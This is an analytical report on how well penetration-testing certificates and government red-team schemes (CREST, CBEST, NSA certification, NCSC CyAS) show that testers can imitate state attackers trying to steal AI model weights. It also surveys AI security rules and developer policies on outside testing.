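An exam board that wanted to fill these gaps would have trouble deciding what to put in the syllabus. The roughly 30 experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but agreed much less about what states can do. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others said no system could present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. The content of a state-grade exam would therefore partly depend on which experts the examiners asked.

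### What a pass says about the best teams

Suppose 100 teams sell security tests, of which five are state-grade, 45 are competent and 50 are weak. Nearly all the state-grade teams hold a certificate, as do most of the competent ones and a fifth of the weak ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Kind of team | Number | Share that hold the certificate | Number of holders | Share of all holders |
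|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-grade | 5 | 95% | 4.75 | 9% |
| Competent | 45 | 85% | 38.25 | 72% |
| Weak | 50 | 20% | 10 | 19% |
| Total | 100 | | 53 | 100% |

A buyer who picks a team at random has a 50% chance of getting a weak one, but only a 19% chance if they pick at random from the 53 certificate holders. This is why a government department that commissions dozens of tests a year is right to insist on certificates.

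The certificate is much less useful to a buyer who wants a state-grade team. It raises the chance of getting one from 5% to 9%, almost entirely by screening out weak teams. There are nine competent teams for every state-grade one among all 100 teams, and still eight among certificate holders.

A certificate multiplies the odds that a team is of one kind rather than another by the ratio of the shares of each kind that hold it. For competent against weak teams, that ratio is 4.25 (85% against 20%). For state-grade against competent teams, it is about 1.1 (95% against 85%), which hardly changes the odds. Better exam supervision or stricter identity checks would lower the 20% but leave the second ratio unchanged.

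The calculation also assumes that the best teams get certified, and some may not. Researchers who sell their discoveries to software companies don't need a place on the Bank of England's list, and former intelligence staff may prefer to stay off public registers. If only 30% of the state-grade teams held the certificate, 1.5 of the 49.75 holders would be state-grade, which is 3%. Among teams without a certificate, the share would be 7%. A buyer with no other information would then be more likely to find a state-grade team by choosing an uncertified one, though four in five uncertified teams would be weak.

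Which of these cases is closer to reality probably varies by market. Red teams that test UK banks have to hold CREST certificates, so the best of those teams will have them. An AI developer that is free to hire anyone chooses from a wider pool, where the certificate is weaker evidence of skill.

A harder exam could separate the top teams. If 60% of state-grade teams passed it, 2% of competent teams and none of the weak ones, then 77% of the holders would be state-grade. But only about four teams in 100 would hold the certificate, too few for a regulator that needs every large bank tested. CREST and the NCSC set their pass marks to produce a reasonable supply of safe, competent testers, so they would have to run a second exam, with far fewer customers to pay for it.

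A pass/fail result also leaves out information that the examiners have. CREST tells candidates their score in each section of the specialist exam, but someone who gets 120 of the 180 marks for breaking in earns the same certificate as someone who gets all 180. Publishing the scores would help a buyer a little, but not much at the very top, where several candidates might get nearly every mark and still differ greatly in what they could do with six months.

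In practice, accreditation is even less informative than this example implies. A CBEST provider can put its certified specialist and manager in charge of testers who have neither certificate. The accreditation is then evidence about only those two people, so the buyer has to ask about the other testers.

### Whether certificates predict performance

Researchers could estimate the percentages in the example by giving certified and uncertified testers the same network, with planted weaknesses, and counting what each found. There seems to be no published study of this kind that covers CREST's certificates or CHECK's testers. CREST's guidance on the specialist exam explains the syllabus, the marks and the equipment, but includes no evidence that people who pass do better on real tests than people who fail.

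Such a study wouldn't be very large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a moderate difference between two groups (half a standard deviation) takes about 64 people in each. If 128 testers each spent a week on the same network, the study would take 128 person-weeks, less than four minimum-size EU tests. CREST or the NCSC could run one every few years and reuse the network as a training exercise.

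A study of 128 ordinary testers could show whether the certificate separates competent testers from weak ones, which is mostly what the people running the schemes need to know. To learn whether it also separates state-grade testers from competent ones, the researchers would need a group already known to be state-grade, and there may not be 64 such testers willing to take part. The researchers would also plant only weaknesses they had thought of, so an unusually inventive tester might get no credit for finding another way in.

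It is hard to compare testers by their results on a single target, because equally skilled testers can differ by chance. Suppose two such testers examine a system with ten weaknesses, and each tester has a 60% chance of finding any given weakness. On average, both will find 3.6 of the ten, only one will find another 4.8, and both will miss 1.6. Their reports will share fewer than half of the findings that appear in either. A customer comparing the reports could easily conclude that one tester was careless, when it would take several targets to tell.

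Chance differences like these are one reason to change providers between CBEST tests, as UK regulators advise. A second team helps less in finding the weaknesses state attackers would exploit, because testers who learned from the same courses and public tools tend to miss the same things.

The NCSC's review of CHECK reports is the closest thing to real evidence. The poor reports that Cradduck described suggest that the 20% in the example shouldn't be zero. The reviews are not evidence for or against the 95%, because a report of good ordinary work looks much the same whether or not its writer could have done more.

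### The case for ordinary testers

Many serious breaches require only a competent tester's skills. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, describes how a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, says it would be only a slight exaggeration to call them a group of teenagers. They got in by tricking people, moved through the network without using any unpublished flaws, and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. They also broke into Microsoft and the login provider Okta.

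States do this as well. RAND cites Operation Aurora, in which attackers took trade secrets from Google and other US companies after a targeted phishing campaign. It also describes the theft from the password manager LastPass, which started on an employee's home computer through a flaw in a media program. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which methods of stealing AI research even an amateur could use. The answers included exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tricking staff. The researchers conclude that these methods succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes, and recommend getting basic security right before worrying about sophisticated attackers. A competent commercial team is good at finding such mistakes. For a company that still has them, a state-grade team would cost far more and report many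 of the same problems.

This is a strong argument for testing with ordinary teams first, but a weaker argument that ordinary teams are enough. The public record of breaches is a skewed sample, because clumsy attacks are more likely to end up in the news. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Ladish makes a similar point from leaked US National Security Agency records, where most of the listed targets are organisations that never appeared in public reports of breaches.

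States also have a reason to hold back unpublished flaws. Each time they use one, somebody may notice and fix it, and Ladish says a replacement can cost millions of dollars. An agency that can get in with a stolen password will use the password and save the flaw for a target it can't get into any other way. So states are often seen using ordinary methods partly because those methods were good enough for the targets.

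The other argument for commercial teams is that some of their members used to do this work for a state, because former intelligence officers take jobs at security firms. RAND assumes that such people can be hired. It recommends that an AI company's own security team include at least one person with hands-on experience of state-level attackers at SL3, and at least ten at SL4.

Some companies have abilities that most governments lack. The Israeli company NSO Group sells hacking software to states, and Ladish describes one of its attacks on iPhones that didn't require the victim to click on anything. The phone received a message containing a PDF file disguised as an image. Processing the file made the phone run a small virtual computer that the attackers had built out of operations on pixels. The phone then deleted the message, and the attackers could use it to record its owner.

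NSO Group is a commercial team, so being commercial doesn't determine how good a team is. But CREST's certificates would not help a buyer find a team with NSO Group's ability, since a person could pass every CREST exam without it. Hiring a former intelligence officer doesn't give a team the agency's full capability either. The officer brings judgement and habits but leaves behind the agency's stock of software flaws, interception equipment and legal cover, and the officer's inside knowledge gets older every year.

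### Why a break-in proves more than a failed attempt

RAND defines its levels so that each one includes the abilities of those below it. If three people from a testing firm can reach a developer's model weights in 12 weeks, an OC4 unit with 100 people and a year can reach them too. The developer has then learned, for the price of an ordinary contract, that its defences on the day of the test were too weak to stop a state.

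The testers may have had help that an outsider would have to obtain, such as an employee's login, but a successful break-in usually still counts against the lab's security. RAND's experts gave an OC4 operation a 60–80% chance of bribing somebody at an average company. RAND also calls for several independent layers of security at SL3 and above, and it counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole, even if the testers started inside the others.

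Testers also take risks that a state might not. A red team that sets off an alarm doesn't cause a diplomatic incident, so a noisy method that works in a test might deter an intelligence agency that wants to remain unnoticed. This matters for long-term spying on a bank, but it is less reassuring when the target is a model's weights, because the thieves still have the file after the alarm goes off.

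The developer will presumably fix whatever weaknesses the testers used, so the results will no longer apply to the current system. They are still a reason to suspect that other ways in exist.

A failed attack does not support the opposite inference, and a certificate does little to change this. Suppose an outsider assessing the same 100 invented teams thinks there is a 50% chance that a usable path to the weights exists. If it does, a state-grade team has a 90% chance of finding it, a competent team 30% and a weak team 10%. The table shows what the outsider should believe after a team reports that it found nothing.

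| Who did the test | Chance of finding a path that exists | Chance that one exists after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 100 teams, at random | 23% | 44% |
| Any of the 53 certificate holders, at random | 32% | 41% |
| A state-grade team | 90% | 9% |

Learning that the testers held a certificate lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance that a path exists from 44% to 41%, while learning that they were state-grade would lower it to 9%. Even a certificate that reliably halved the risk of hiring a bad team would be nearly worthless for this purpose, because most certified teams would be competent commercial ones that miss the path 70% of the time.

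Hiring additional competent teams helps if they fail for different reasons. If three teams tested the system and each independently had a 30% chance of finding the path, all three would miss it 34% of the time, and three clean reports would lower the outsider's estimate to about 26%. But if the path runs through an unpublished flaw in the developer's remote-access software, and none of the three teams has anyone who looks for such flaws, the second and third reports add nothing to the first.

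A clean report from a competent team is reasonable evidence that an OC2 attacker would struggle, since a few professionals with several weeks have tried much the same thing and failed. It may also be some evidence about criminal groups at OC3, if the test was long and the team could choose its own route. But in 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible for anybody, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A clean commercial test does not prove that a developer has reached SL5, because such a test could hardly have shown that it fell short.

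## Does any government scheme certify teams that imitate state attackers?

Two intelligence agencies help to approve red teams, and they know better than any exam board what a state's hackers can do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) assesses teams that belong to the Pentagon. In Britain, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre began approving commercial red teams in November 2026. The American scheme comes closer to testing state-level skill, but private companies can hire only teams approved under the British one.

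### How the Pentagon approves a red team

The US Department of Defense has red teams that attack its own networks, weapons and control systems to find out what an enemy could do. The rules for these teams are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), an instruction that took effect in January 2024. A team can include military staff, civilians and contractors, and needs several approvals before it can attack anything:

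1. **Nomination.** The head of a part of the department, such as the Navy or a defence agency, nominates one of its own teams.
2. **Certification.** The NSA assesses the team and sends a recommendation to US Cyber Command, which directs the military's operations in cyberspace.
3. **Accreditation.** Cyber Command authorises the team to operate across the department's networks.
4. **Permission for each test.** The official responsible for a particular network lets the team in for a specific event.

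The Pentagon and CREST use "certification" and "accreditation" differently. CREST certifies people and accredits companies. In the Pentagon's scheme, the NSA certifies whole teams, and accreditation is permission to operate. A tester who leaves a certified team for a security firm can list the experience on a CV but does not keep the certification.

The Coast Guard went through this process recently. It created a team of defenders in 2017, but its leaders took longer to accept the case for a red team, which they approved in 2021. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the officer in charge, Kenneth Miltenberger, almost immediately began gathering the documents and training that the NSA requires. The NSA then does the assessment itself. Miltenberger called the process "a huge hill to climb". He has reason to be proud of his team, but his account suggests that certification involves much more than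 sending in policies.

### What the NSA assesses

The NSA has to evaluate whether a team can "emulate cyber adversaries" and do so with minimal risk to the Pentagon's networks. Its evaluators use a handbook and a set of scoring metrics. The Pentagon's instruction names both documents but doesn't reproduce them, so readers can't tell from it how a team earns points or how many it needs.

Certification is therefore partly a judgement of skill, made by the NSA, which itself breaks into foreign networks. But the result is only a yes or no on whether the team may operate. The instruction has no equivalent of RAND's operational capacity levels, so an outsider can't tell from certification whether the NSA considers a team a match for criminals, an ordinary state operation or a top-priority one.

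Assessing whole teams avoids a weakness of CBEST, where a certified manager and specialist can lead testers who have no certificates. But a team's members can all change after it is certified. If four people pass the assessment and the two best leave a year later, the certification is weaker evidence of the team's skill. To address this, Cyber Command requires teams to report significant changes in personnel. The NSA also reviews its standards every year, or as needed, but the instruction sets no date by which a team must take the assessment again.

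The department also has standards for individuals. Cyber Command and the NSA set minimum operator training, partly so that teams can borrow each other's operators. In December 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) listed guidance for a "Red Team Specialist" job among the resources for its cyber workforce. These standards resemble the British exams and titles more closely than the team assessment does, but they supplement that assessment rather than replace it.

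### What a military team has that a commercial one lacks

State attackers get much of their advantage from the organisation behind them, and the Pentagon gives its red teams some of the same support. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign hackers' methods, using intercepted communications and other sources, and sends its reports to the heads of the red teams. The agency also works with the officials who control the department's most secret programmes, so that the teams can get the information and capabilities they need. The NSA runs a forum where teams share intelligence and techniques, and holds a regular meeting called the "Red Team Huddle".

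A commercial team imitating the same foreign agency has to work mostly from published reports of past attacks, which cover a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The military team may know about methods that no security firm has written about.

Cyber Command also tells military teams how to collect, catalogue and distribute the tools they build, so a small team can use software that it couldn't have written alone. Teams must follow a standard development process, meant to make sure that tools are safe and reliable, and produce the evidence behind their tool kits on request. In return, an accredited team doesn't need separate security approval for its tools on each network. This is better than the arrangement under CHECK, where a tester has to explain an extra tool to the customer before using it.

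The teams also work on targets that few commercial testers see, including radio links, weapons systems and the barriers between networks of different classification. But this experience would be of limited use against a company that keeps its valuable data on ordinary servers.

None of this makes a red team equal to a foreign intelligence service. The instruction gives no team sizes or budgets, and it doesn't provide for the spy recruitment or years of preparation that RAND includes in its top category. But it does provide for a continuing flow of secret information about the attackers the team has to imitate, which no exam can supply.

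### How much of its skill a team can use

A certified team normally has to be able to perform three roles, unless the department's chief information officer grants an exception:

- **Tester.** The team attacks a system that the department is developing or buying. It can work openly with the people responsible for the system.
- **Assessor.** The team attacks a live network while imitating an adversary. Only a few "trusted agents" know what it is doing, and they sign non-disclosure agreements first.
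- **Aggressor.** The team plays the enemy in a military exercise and, if possible, reproduces the abilities of a specific foreign group.

The assessor's role is the closest to a CBEST test, and a failed attack in that role is the best evidence of strong defences. A failed attack by an aggressor is weaker evidence, because the team has to work at a pace that suits the people in training and may disrupt their work only as far as the exercise's controllers allow.

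The Pentagon's test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has complained about these restrictions. It sponsors a red team in every exercise it takes part in. In its review of fiscal year 2021, DOT&E found that exercise authorities "seldom permit warfighters to experience representative adversarial cyber effects". Commanders' reluctance is understandable, because an exercise in which communications fail on the first morning may teach the troops little else. But a unit that has completed several exercises with a certified red team may never have faced that team's full capabilities.

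DOT&E also warned that the Pentagon's defences were falling further behind its adversaries' ability to attack. The warning was about defenders, so it doesn't show whether the red teams were keeping up. But it makes the restrictions more harmful, because troops who never face a realistic attack in training will first face one in a conflict.

### Are there enough certified teams?

The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, counted ten approved red teams in September 2019. If each team ran 12-week tests back to back, the ten could complete about 43 tests a year. The 12-week length is an assumption, and some tests are much shorter, but ten teams are not many for a department that has to test its live networks, new weapons and exercises.

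The 2024 instruction implies that demand for red teams exceeded supply. It requires parts of the department to report every year on requests they couldn't meet, and several senior officials to work together on a plan to recruit more red-team experts. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress had already asked for an assessment of the teams' capabilities and capacity, and of demand for them.

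Cooper and Harris (2020), who work at a US Navy training centre, describe "a myriad of challenges" to the training and readiness of the existing teams that test new systems. Their paper, *Capture-the-Flag*, examines whether hacking contests could help. Skills fade when a busy team has no time to train, which is a reason to treat a certification as a record of one assessment. This also makes it more important that the instruction sets no retest date.

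In December 2012, the Inspector General also publicly criticised how the department certified and accredited red teams. The audit found that teams did not report their results effectively to the organisations they had attacked or to other red teams, and that the attacked organisations often failed to fix or even track the weaknesses. The Inspector General returned to the subject in 2020, and the department says its 2024 instruction addresses gaps found in that audit.

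### The NCSC's new scheme for commercial red teams

Britain's Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme (CyAS) approves private firms. The NCSC announced it at its 2025 CYBERUK conference, and Rowe's *Cyber Resilience Test, Simulation schemes* reported then that it would launch in early summer. The NCSC published the scheme's first documents in September 2026 and opened it that November, more than a year late, as a "Minimum Viable Product", or basic first version. The NCSC wants to test demand and improve the method before it runs the scheme in full.

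Like most accreditation, the scheme is a response to uneven quality. In *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*, a blog post about the new documents, NCSC says that the quality of adversary simulation on the market "can vary significantly". This is striking because British firms could already buy red-team tests from CREST-accredited companies.

The new tests differ from both CHECK and CBEST:

| | CHECK | CBEST | CyAS |
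|---|---|---|---|
| What guides the attack | The agreed scope and a minimum list of checks | Scenarios from a threat-intelligence firm | The testers' own study of the customer |
| Main purpose | To find and fix weaknesses in a system | To see whether likely attackers could disrupt important services | To see whether the customer can prevent, detect and respond to an attack |
| Usual length | Depends on the scope | About 14 weeks of testing | 8 to 12 weeks |
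| Who approves the firms | NCSC | Bank of England, with CREST membership | NCSC |

The first row matters most. A CBEST tester receives a description of an attacker and imitates that attacker's known methods. Under CyAS, testers study the customer's technology and exposure, then choose whatever tools and techniques will achieve the agreed objectives. The NCSC says it doesn't want them "constrained by documented tactics, techniques and procedures". This is closer to how state hackers work, since they don't limit themselves to methods that security firms have documented.

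Testing without a script also makes the result depend more on the testers. A mediocre team with a good script will at least try everything in the script, including methods it would not have thought of. Without one, the same team will try what it already knows. Since the freedom helps excellent teams and hurts weak ones, a scheme like this needs a stricter entry test than one based on scripts.

Customers can choose between two starting points, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues advice on cyber adversary simulation*. In a "full-spectrum" test, the team starts outside the network and has to break in. In an "assumed breach" test, it starts inside, as if it had already broken in, and tries to reach something valuable. The NCSC thinks assumed breach can offer better value to organisations with mature security.

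Assumed breach also helps customers worried about states because it starts the team inside the outer defences. A state may have several unpublished flaws that would get it through those defences, while a commercial team may have none, and starting inside removes that difference. But the team still has to move around unnoticed, which states are also especially good at. A clean result is no evidence that the outer defences work, because nobody attacked them.

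The time allowed is short for imitating a state attacker. Five testers working full time for 12 weeks would put in 60 person-weeks, a little over 1% of the effort in a full-size OC4 operation on RAND's scale.

### What a firm has to show to join CyAS

Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme* (2026) summarises the standard that applicants must meet. It has four sections:

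- **Company:** network security, technical competence, a UK location and defined responsibilities for staff.
- **Technical:** the method that the firm must follow before and during a test.
- **Report writing:** what a report must contain.
- **Individual competency:** standards for people in important roles, such as the engagement manager.

Firms must also hold the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate and follow rules on subcontracting, conflicts of interest, ethics and complaints. ITPro's *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme* adds that testers must work from the UK and customers can pause or stop a test at any time.

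Neither Mondaq's summary nor ITPro's reports mention a stage at which the NCSC watches an applicant attack something. The NCSC will assess the company, its key people, its technical delivery and its reporting, and it could do all of this from documents and interviews. If it does, CyAS asks much more of teams than CHECK does, but improves much less on how CHECK tests whether they can do it. The NSA's assessment of a team's ability to imitate adversaries looks like the stronger entry test.

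The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, promised assessments by "the very best adversary simulation experts". It is too early to know whether the scheme will select such experts. The NCSC could find out by testing every applicant on the same practice network. Starting now would be cheapest, while the scheme is small.

CyAS also has no separate grade for teams that imitate state attackers. The NCSC's *Assured Cyber Incident Response* scheme, for firms that investigate break-ins, has an "Enhanced Level". A similar level in CyAS would let the NCSC keep a broad list of firms for most customers and a short one for the few that expect a state to attack them.

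### GBEST

British government departments have a counterpart to CBEST called GBEST, which has much less public documentation. The testing firm Dionach lists GBEST in its *Adversary Simulation Services*, alongside CREST's STAR, STAR-FS and TIBER-EU, as one of the standards behind its methods. The list shows that firms market the same red-team services to government and to banks, but it is an advertisement and doesn't explain how anyone checks the testers' skill. Without published entry requirements, a firm's GBEST experience is mainly useful as a reason for a buyer to ask which departments it has tested and what happened.

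### Whether a private company can use these teams

A private company can't hire a certified Pentagon team to test its own security. Only parts of the department can nominate teams, and the teams exist to serve the department. The main exception is for companies that sell to the department. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires all contracts for cloud services to include independent, "threat-representative" testing by a certified and accredited red team. A military red team can therefore test a commercial provider's cloud service.

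That might be the most demanding test the provider ever gets, but the provider doesn't control it, and the requirement applies only to the service the department is buying. A company that sells the military one cloud product would learn little about the rest of its network, and it would need the department's agreement to publish much about the result.

A company can hire former members of certified teams, including contractors. Their service is a good sign, because the NSA assessed their team and they may have attacked live military networks. The company should still ask what each person did there and when, since certified teams also need people to plan tests and write reports.

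CyAS is meant for public and commercial customers, including government departments, regulators, operators of essential services and any organisation that "otherwise requires" services in line with the NCSC's advice. That last category seems wide enough to include a company that no regulator oversees, though the NCSC may interpret it narrowly while the scheme is new. A foreign company would have to accept a team working from the UK, with its attack infrastructure there "wherever reasonably possible". The NCSC advises all customers to understand their risks and have good monitoring before they use the scheme.

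### What outsiders can see

Each Pentagon red team reports its findings, methods and effects to the organisation it attacked, and the department tracks the repairs. Officials with access to these reports and to the NSA's scores could check whether the teams that scored best also did best on real networks. That comparison would be much better evidence about the value of a certificate than anything available for CREST's exams, but the department is very unlikely to publish it because it would describe the US military's weaknesses in detail.

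The public can see the number of teams, general findings from DOT&E and occasional audits. The audits are valuable because they cover the approval process as well as the tests. CREST, by contrast, kept its investigator's report on the 2020 exam leak private.

The NCSC lists approved CyAS firms on its website, and the standard they must meet is also public. Firms must register every test with the NCSC in advance, which makes it harder for a customer to commission three tests and tell the NCSC only about the most flattering one. Investors and the public would still see only what the customer chose to release.

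The NCSC also intends the tests to show where defences work and where they need improving, not to produce a pass or fail. A reader assessing a company's claim to have "passed" a CyAS test would need to know the objectives, where the testers started and how far they got.

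## What do AI rules and AI developers say about who tests their security?

Financial regulators set conditions for the people who test a bank's security by attacking its systems. Lawmakers in Europe and the US now want outsiders to examine AI companies too, but mostly in a different way.

People in the AI industry use "red-teaming" for two kinds of test. In one, outsiders give a model hacking tasks and count how many it completes, to learn whether it could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, for example. In the other, they attack the company that owns the model, to learn whether a criminal could steal it. A developer who announces that outside experts red-teamed a new model usually means the first kind, so the announcement doesn't show how well the company protects the model's weights. Someone who is good at one kind of test may never have done the other.

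### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives those companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter.

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have to let independent outsiders evaluate their models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union Publishes Its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the drafters discussed removing this requirement but kept it in the final version. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already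 complies, or if it can't appoint an appropriately qualified evaluator. DORA has a similar exception for banks. A company with a tight launch date and a small budget may well fail to find a qualified evaluator, so the requirement's effect depends a lot on how much proof officials demand that the company looked for one.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the Code also requires signatories to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and buildings, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, including by insiders.

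Each company decides what "adequate" means by setting a security goal, in which it names the attackers its defences are supposed to stop. The goal has to include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and it should include states if the company itself expects one to attack. The Code's list of security measures includes reviews by independent outsiders and exercises in which a red team picked by the company looks for gaps in networks and buildings.

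A company whose security goal names only criminals and insiders as threats is aiming for roughly RAND's SL3. It could satisfy the Code with a red team far too weak to imitate a state attacker.

### California and New York ask for a description

California passed the first US law on frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. It is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53. A large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles a list of subjects. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, sets out the list, and two of the items bear on testing:

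- how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether its measures against them work
- how it secures unreleased model weights from people who might change or take them, whether they work for the company or not

The law requires the developer to describe its approach to these subjects, so a company could comply without hiring anyone to attack its network. For example, it could explain that biologists test its models for dangerous knowledge and that it encrypts its weights.

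New York's RAISE Act also requires developers only to describe their use of third parties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out in a comparison of the state laws.

California developers must also publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must state what part any third-party evaluators played in assessing catastrophic risks. This requirement mainly concerns the model, so a developer could meet it without mentioning any security testers.

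Developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It makes sense to hide the route a red team took into the network. But cybersecurity is a weak reason to leave out the testing firm's name, how many weeks it had and which attacker it imitated, because these details would be of little use to a thief.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the requirement starts on 1 January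 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, and that a new audit is due every year.

The law sets conditions for the auditor. Skadden lists "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and work that follows generally accepted auditing standards. Morrison Foerster adds that auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer can't tie their payment to the result. These independence rules are stricter than those for penetration testers in the UK, where accredited firms often want repeat business from the customers they test.

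But an auditor has a different job from a tester. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks. Skadden describes the audit a little more broadly, as also covering the law's other obligations and the developer's internal controls. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do.

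Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside firm will test the company's network every year. The auditor asks for the contract and the report, sees that a test took place in March, and records that the developer complied. The auditor would record the same finding whether the firm sent two recently qualified testers or six former intelligence officers. An expert on AI model safety may not know how to tell these teams apart, and the law doesn't require them to.

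If the framework had promised a test by people with a record of finding unpublished flaws, the auditor could check whether the developer kept that promise. But the developer writes the framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so annual audits could encourage developers to promise less. Publication reduces this incentive because customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks, but only if they know enough about security testing to notice what is missing.

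The CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industry, has objected that these audits don't yet have a standard method, credentialed auditors or agreement on what evidence they need, according to a summary by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The technology companies it represents have an obvious interest in delay, but its description is fair. Existing schemes could fill part of the gap, since an auditor could treat a firm's membership of CHECK or CREST as evidence that its network test was at least competent. Neither scheme examines anyone on the safety of AI models.

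### California's register of auditors

California is trying to create a profession of independent AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The bills appear to be AB 1405, which deals with auditors, and SB 813, which began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations to check developers' safety measures.

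California's AB 1405 resembles tester accreditation more closely than any other AI rule does. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) requires auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and follow minimum standards whenever another state law calls for an AI audit. A March 2026 version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405*, requires auditors to follow industry standards, bans conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of what auditors learn, and has the agency handle reports of misconduct.

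Like CREST's accreditation of companies, this makes it possible to remove a bad auditor. AGORA's summary mentions no exam, so enrolment would be weaker evidence of ability than even an entry-level penetration-testing certificate.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What outsiders do | Who may do it | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluate models, with exemptions. Security reviews and red-teaming are among the listed security measures. | "Appropriately qualified" model evaluators | The company chooses, but must include insiders and non-state groups |
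| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer describes | No qualification | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Whatever the developer describes | No qualification | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance every year from 2028 | Independent auditors competent in the safety of frontier models | None |
| California AB 1405 | Carry out audits that other state laws require | Auditors enrolled with the state | None |

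President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Like the Illinois law, it relies on an auditor, who could examine a company's internal controls thoroughly without trying to break into its systems.

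### What developers have published

Some developers have been more specific about their testers than any of these laws require. In the October 2024 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected a set of defences called the ASL-3 Security Standard to be tested by independent red-teamers who had a strong reputation in the industry and had won recognition in competitions. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

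The 2024 edition also specified which attackers the ASL-3 defences were meant to stop. These included criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic, so passing a test of the defences would not have shown that they could stop a determined state. This scope is close to RAND's SL3, and the red-teamers the policy describes seem similar to those RAND calls for at that level. The policy only describes plans and does not record who carried out a particular test or how long they had.

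Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends one of RAND's security levels for models that reach certain capabilities. RAND describes which attackers that level covers and what sort of red team it thinks the level needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists regular checks by third-party auditors among its security controls, but does not specify how much of the work is reading documents and how much is attacking.

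Outsiders mostly have to guess how well the companies are doing. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker from the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The speaker stressed that none of this was public. If the estimate is right, most labs have reached the point where RAND asks for an elite tester instead of an accredited one.

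### How RAND's testing grows with each level

The quality of the team is only part of what changes in RAND's lists. The company also tests more things, more often.

At SL1, the developer's own security staff look for flaws at least once a year. SL2 adds the accredited outside test, payments to members of the public who report weaknesses, and practice phishing emails that the security team sends to its colleagues. At SL3, the security team tests continuously and concentrates on the software through which researchers use the weights. Testers also try to get into the buildings. The elite outside team can have almost any access or information it asks for if this lets it examine another part of the system.

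At SL4, the company also tries to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. People keep researching new ways to attack the software that handles the weights, and the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

Theft attempts address the question that matters most to the public more directly than a list of weaknesses does, but their results depend heavily on who makes them. An automated script that tries to copy a file out of the network every night will show whether yesterday's controls still work, but it won't try a route that its author hadn't thought of.

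The work also grows with the number of independent security layers that RAND calls for, which is two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Reviewers test each layer separately. If every layer at SL5 got its own minimum-size EU test, at 36 person-weeks each, the total would be 288 person-weeks, or more than five person-years. The layers would also be quite different, so a tester who is very good at moving through Windows networks may be of no use against a custom-built chip or a guarded door.

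### What the SL5 draft asks of testers

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to write a standard for SL5, RAND's top security level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from several labs contributed. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this doesn't mean they endorse the standard.

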